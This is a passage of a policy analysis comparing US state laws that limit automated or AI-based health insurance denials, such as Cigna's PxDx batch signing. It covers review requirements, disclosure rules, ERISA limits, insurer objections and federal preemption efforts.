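Texas bars insurers and review companies from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly," a medical denial. The ban applies to plans issued or renewed since January 2026. If software flags a claim and a doctor signs the denial without reading the claim, the software has arguably made at least part of the decision. The law defines an algorithm broadly enough to include PxDx, and the insurance commissioner may audit these systems at any time.

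The committee version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025) was stricter than the final law: it would have barred software from suggesting a denial and allowed only a Texas-licensed physician in the same or a similar specialty to refuse care that a physician had ordered. Because legislators removed that language, insurers can argue that software may still recommend denials. The final law does not specify what the doctor must do with a recommendation.

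Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care. Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics, a legal newsletter, reports that insurers must also review their tools' performance every quarter and let the insurance commissioner inspect the tools. Neither the newsletter's summary nor the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025), as introduced, mentions batches, quotas or the time a reviewer spends on a case.

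A 2026 Maryland law may be more useful for detecting problems. It requires quarterly reports on denials and lets the commissioner investigate significant increases, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026) by RISE, which organizes health insurance conferences. Such reports could show the effect of a higher threshold like EviCore's, which would not be visible in individual files.

Nebraska's law is the most detailed of the three and would probably do the least about PxDx. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) normally requires a physician to make any denial of prior authorization. It requires the physician who handles an appeal to consider the relevant medical records, but it does not explicitly require this for the first denial, and most patients never appeal.

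Under the bill, an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm" also may not be the sole basis for a medical denial. Cigna insists that PxDx is not AI, which would matter here because the bill doesn't define the phrase. The bill's rules on who makes a denial would not apply to PxDx, because they cover only prior authorization and PxDx reviewed claims after treatment.

Nebraska bars review companies from earning money based on how many denials they issue, and from rewarding or penalizing reviewers on that basis. But the rule would probably allow both Cigna's dashboard, which reportedly measured cases handled and time worked, and naviHealth's target, which compared patients' stays with a prediction, because neither counted denials.

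One of Nebraska's protections could encourage hasty reviews. A request counts as approved if the reviewer misses the deadline, which is 72 hours for urgent requests and seven days for others. This helps patients who have been waiting, but it adds to the pressure that any deadline puts on reviewers.

### Florida's attempt to record decision times

The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) came closer than any other bill to giving regulators useful logs, but it failed. Before denying a claim, a person would have had to analyze its facts independently of any AI system and check the system's output. Insurers would have had to record who made each decision, its date and time, and any information the AI had provided. The reviewer would have needed legal authority to deny claims but would not have had to be a clinician.

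The House passed the bill 108 to 0 on March 5, 2026, and it died in a Senate committee eight days later (Florida Senate, 2026). Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby, had opposed it.

Recording the time of each decision can expose an impossible workload, even though it does not show when the reviewer opened the file. Cigna's busiest doctor signed about 2,900 PxDx denials per working day in early 2022, which left at most ten seconds for each in an eight-hour day. A regulator could work this out from just her name and the dates of the denials.

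### A 1.2-second signature under each law

The table applies the four tests to the six bills. The last column assumes that a doctor signed a batch of denials after treatment, spent 1.2 seconds on each and opened no records.

| Bill | Forbids batch signing | Requires opening the record | Limits quotas or pay | Gives regulators review times | What the doctor would violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
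| California SB 1120 | Not explicitly | Yes, where the history is relevant | No | No | The duty to consider the patient's history and circumstances |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Yes, unless the doctor reviews each denial | Not explicitly | No | No | The duty of individual review |
| Texas SB 815 | No | No | No | No | Perhaps the ban on decisions by software |
| Maryland HB 820 | No | No | No | No | Perhaps the ban on decisions by software |
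| Nebraska LB 77 | No | Only on appeal | Only pay or penalties tied to the number of denials | No | Probably nothing |
| Florida HB 527 (failed) | Yes, in effect | Not explicitly, but requires analysis of the facts | No | Time of each decision, but not its length | The duty of independent analysis |

Other laws in the same states may fill some of these gaps, but none of the five enacted laws limits how fast an insurer may require its doctors to work or requires the insurer to record how long they take. Arizona and California have the best rules against a 1.2-second review, but their regulators would have to discover such a review themselves.

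### The laws of 2026

RISE counts seven states that passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026. Six of them deal with medical denials:

| State | In force | Rule on the decision | Disclosure or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 2026 | A licensed health professional denies, and AI may not be the only means | Annual reports on denials made with AI |
| Iowa | July 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis, and a qualified reviewer decides | Written reasons that name the criteria |
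| Alabama | October 2026 | The decision must reflect the patient's history and circumstances | Annual certification of safeguards |
| Colorado | January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews the denial before the insurer issues it | Regular accuracy audits |
| Georgia | January 2027 | AI may not override a clinical peer | No duty to tell patients or doctors about AI |
| Utah | January 2027 | The denial must rest on the reviewer's independent medical judgment | Public denial statistics and disclosure of AI use |

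The detail about disclosure in Georgia comes from PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026), a summary of a law firm's survey. Utah's standard resembles Arizona's and is probably the hardest of the six to satisfy with a quick click. A "sole basis" rule like Iowa's is easier, because an insurer can cite a doctor's glance at the codes as a second basis. RISE mentions no quotas or records of review time in any of the six.

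The seventh law, in Illinois, concerns downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. From 2028, a person must review each downcoding decision. A similar rule has been in force in Indiana since July 2026. These laws address a gap that KFF points out. Most state laws cover only judgments about medical necessity, not administrative decisions on claims. An insurer could relabel a PxDx denial as a coding rejection, as Medicare does, and might then not need a doctor to review it.

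### Plans beyond the states' reach

SB 1120 and similar laws do little for members of self-funded employer plans because of ERISA. About 90 million people have coverage that states regulate, compared with 156 million in employer plans, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results*. This comparison somewhat understates the states' reach, because states can regulate the policies that employers buy from insurers.

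Monahan (2026) calls the combination of automated denials, weak remedies and overridden state laws "Kafka-esque" in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, a review of a forthcoming law article by Jennifer Oliva.

These state laws do not apply to Medicare Advantage, which follows federal rules, so they would not have helped the nursing-home patients in the nH Predict cases. They can partly cover Medicaid plans, although SB 1120 applies to California's only if the state gets any federal approval it needs.

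Congress could extend the requirement to self-funded plans. Skeete's *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026* summarizes a House bill that would require a licensed professional to decide each medical denial personally, without presuming that the AI was right. Insurers would also have to disclose the reviewer's credentials.

### Objections from insurers

Insurers' associations argue that many of these laws duplicate existing ones. The Texas Association of Health Plans (TAHP, 2025) pointed out that existing law already allowed only a licensed Texas doctor to find care medically unnecessary, and required insurers to offer the treating physician a discussion before denying prior authorization. The objection has some force in Texas, because the new law repeats the requirement for a human decision without defining a review. It is weaker in Arizona, where the new rule requires more of the doctor than the signature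 required before.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, supports state rules. He told KFF Health News that insurers already use AI but doctors still face delays, opaque decisions and "crushing administrative work". Alex Bores, a New York legislator and computer scientist, argued that people already find insurers' answers hard to understand and that software that cannot produce an explanation for its decisions would make this worse.

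The second objection is cost. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents nonprofit insurers, said that dealing with a patchwork of state and federal laws takes time away from getting patients the right care. Public estimates cover only the states' own expenses. The Nebraska Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (2025) put these at about $543,000 a year for an early version of the bill, with $500,000 in revenue to offset them. Arizona's budget staff said they could not estimate the cost in advance.

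The cost to insurers depends on how much review a law requires. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told Congress in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial". If so, a ban on denials by AI should cost Cigna little. Requiring clinicians to read every file would cost much more and could lead insurers to pay claims for cheap tests without reviewing them. Patients would then get fewer wrongful denials of cheap care, but everyone's premiums would also pay for some useless tests.

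Insurers also warn of delay. TAHP says AI makes prior authorization faster, and AHIP, the insurers' national association, says it can reduce administrative work and improve care. But the laws of California, Arizona, Texas, Maryland and Nebraska let software approve requests. A more careful review would mainly slow requests the software did not approve, and California and Nebraska limit how long those can take. A patient with an urgent request could still wait longer within those limits.

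Insurers have not opposed every bill. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska's *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act signed into law* describes how the company worked with the state's hospital and medical associations to find a compromise. In Rhode Island, Senator Linda Ujifusa said insurers opposed her bill to restrict AI in denials, which passed only one chamber in 2025. AHIP criticized that bill and wants a single national approach.

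### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

President Trump also wants a national approach with fewer restrictions. In 2025, congressional Republicans failed to get a 10-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget law. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funding.

The order probably cannot override state insurance laws by itself. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, said that the power to override state law generally belongs to Congress, which had twice declined to use it against state AI laws. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* reaches the same conclusion but warns that the threat of a federal lawsuit pressures states.

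In 2026 the administration asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving states free to enforce general laws against fraud and consumer harm. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House followed with a draft bill that would ban state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That ban probably wouldn't cover laws on how insurers use software. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

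Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so the state laws remain in force. If Congress passes a broad override, Arizona's law may be among the least likely to be affected, because it regulates medical directors and never mentions AI, whereas the Texas and Maryland laws are explicitly about software.

### Enforcement so far

There appears to be no public record of a penalty under any of these state laws for a nominal review. Most of the laws are less than two years old, and some have not taken effect. Regulators can also use older powers. According to KFF, at least 25 states had issued guidance by April 2026 based on a 2023 model from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, under which they can ask insurers how they use AI and with what results. A regulator could presumably also ask for review times. But large insurers can easily absorb state fines, according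 to InsuranceNewsNet, and Connecticut's $8,500 fine against Cigna in 2022 was too small to be much of a deterrent.

The closest example of enforcement is a federal case, described by KFF, that did not depend on any AI law. The Labor Department alleged that a large administrator of employer plans had automatically denied claims in bulk without evaluating whether each treatment was medically necessary, in breach of ERISA's claims rules and the company's duties to members. The settlement set up a fund to compensate people for improperly denied claims. The department can bring such cases over self-funded plans, which the state laws mostly cannot reach.
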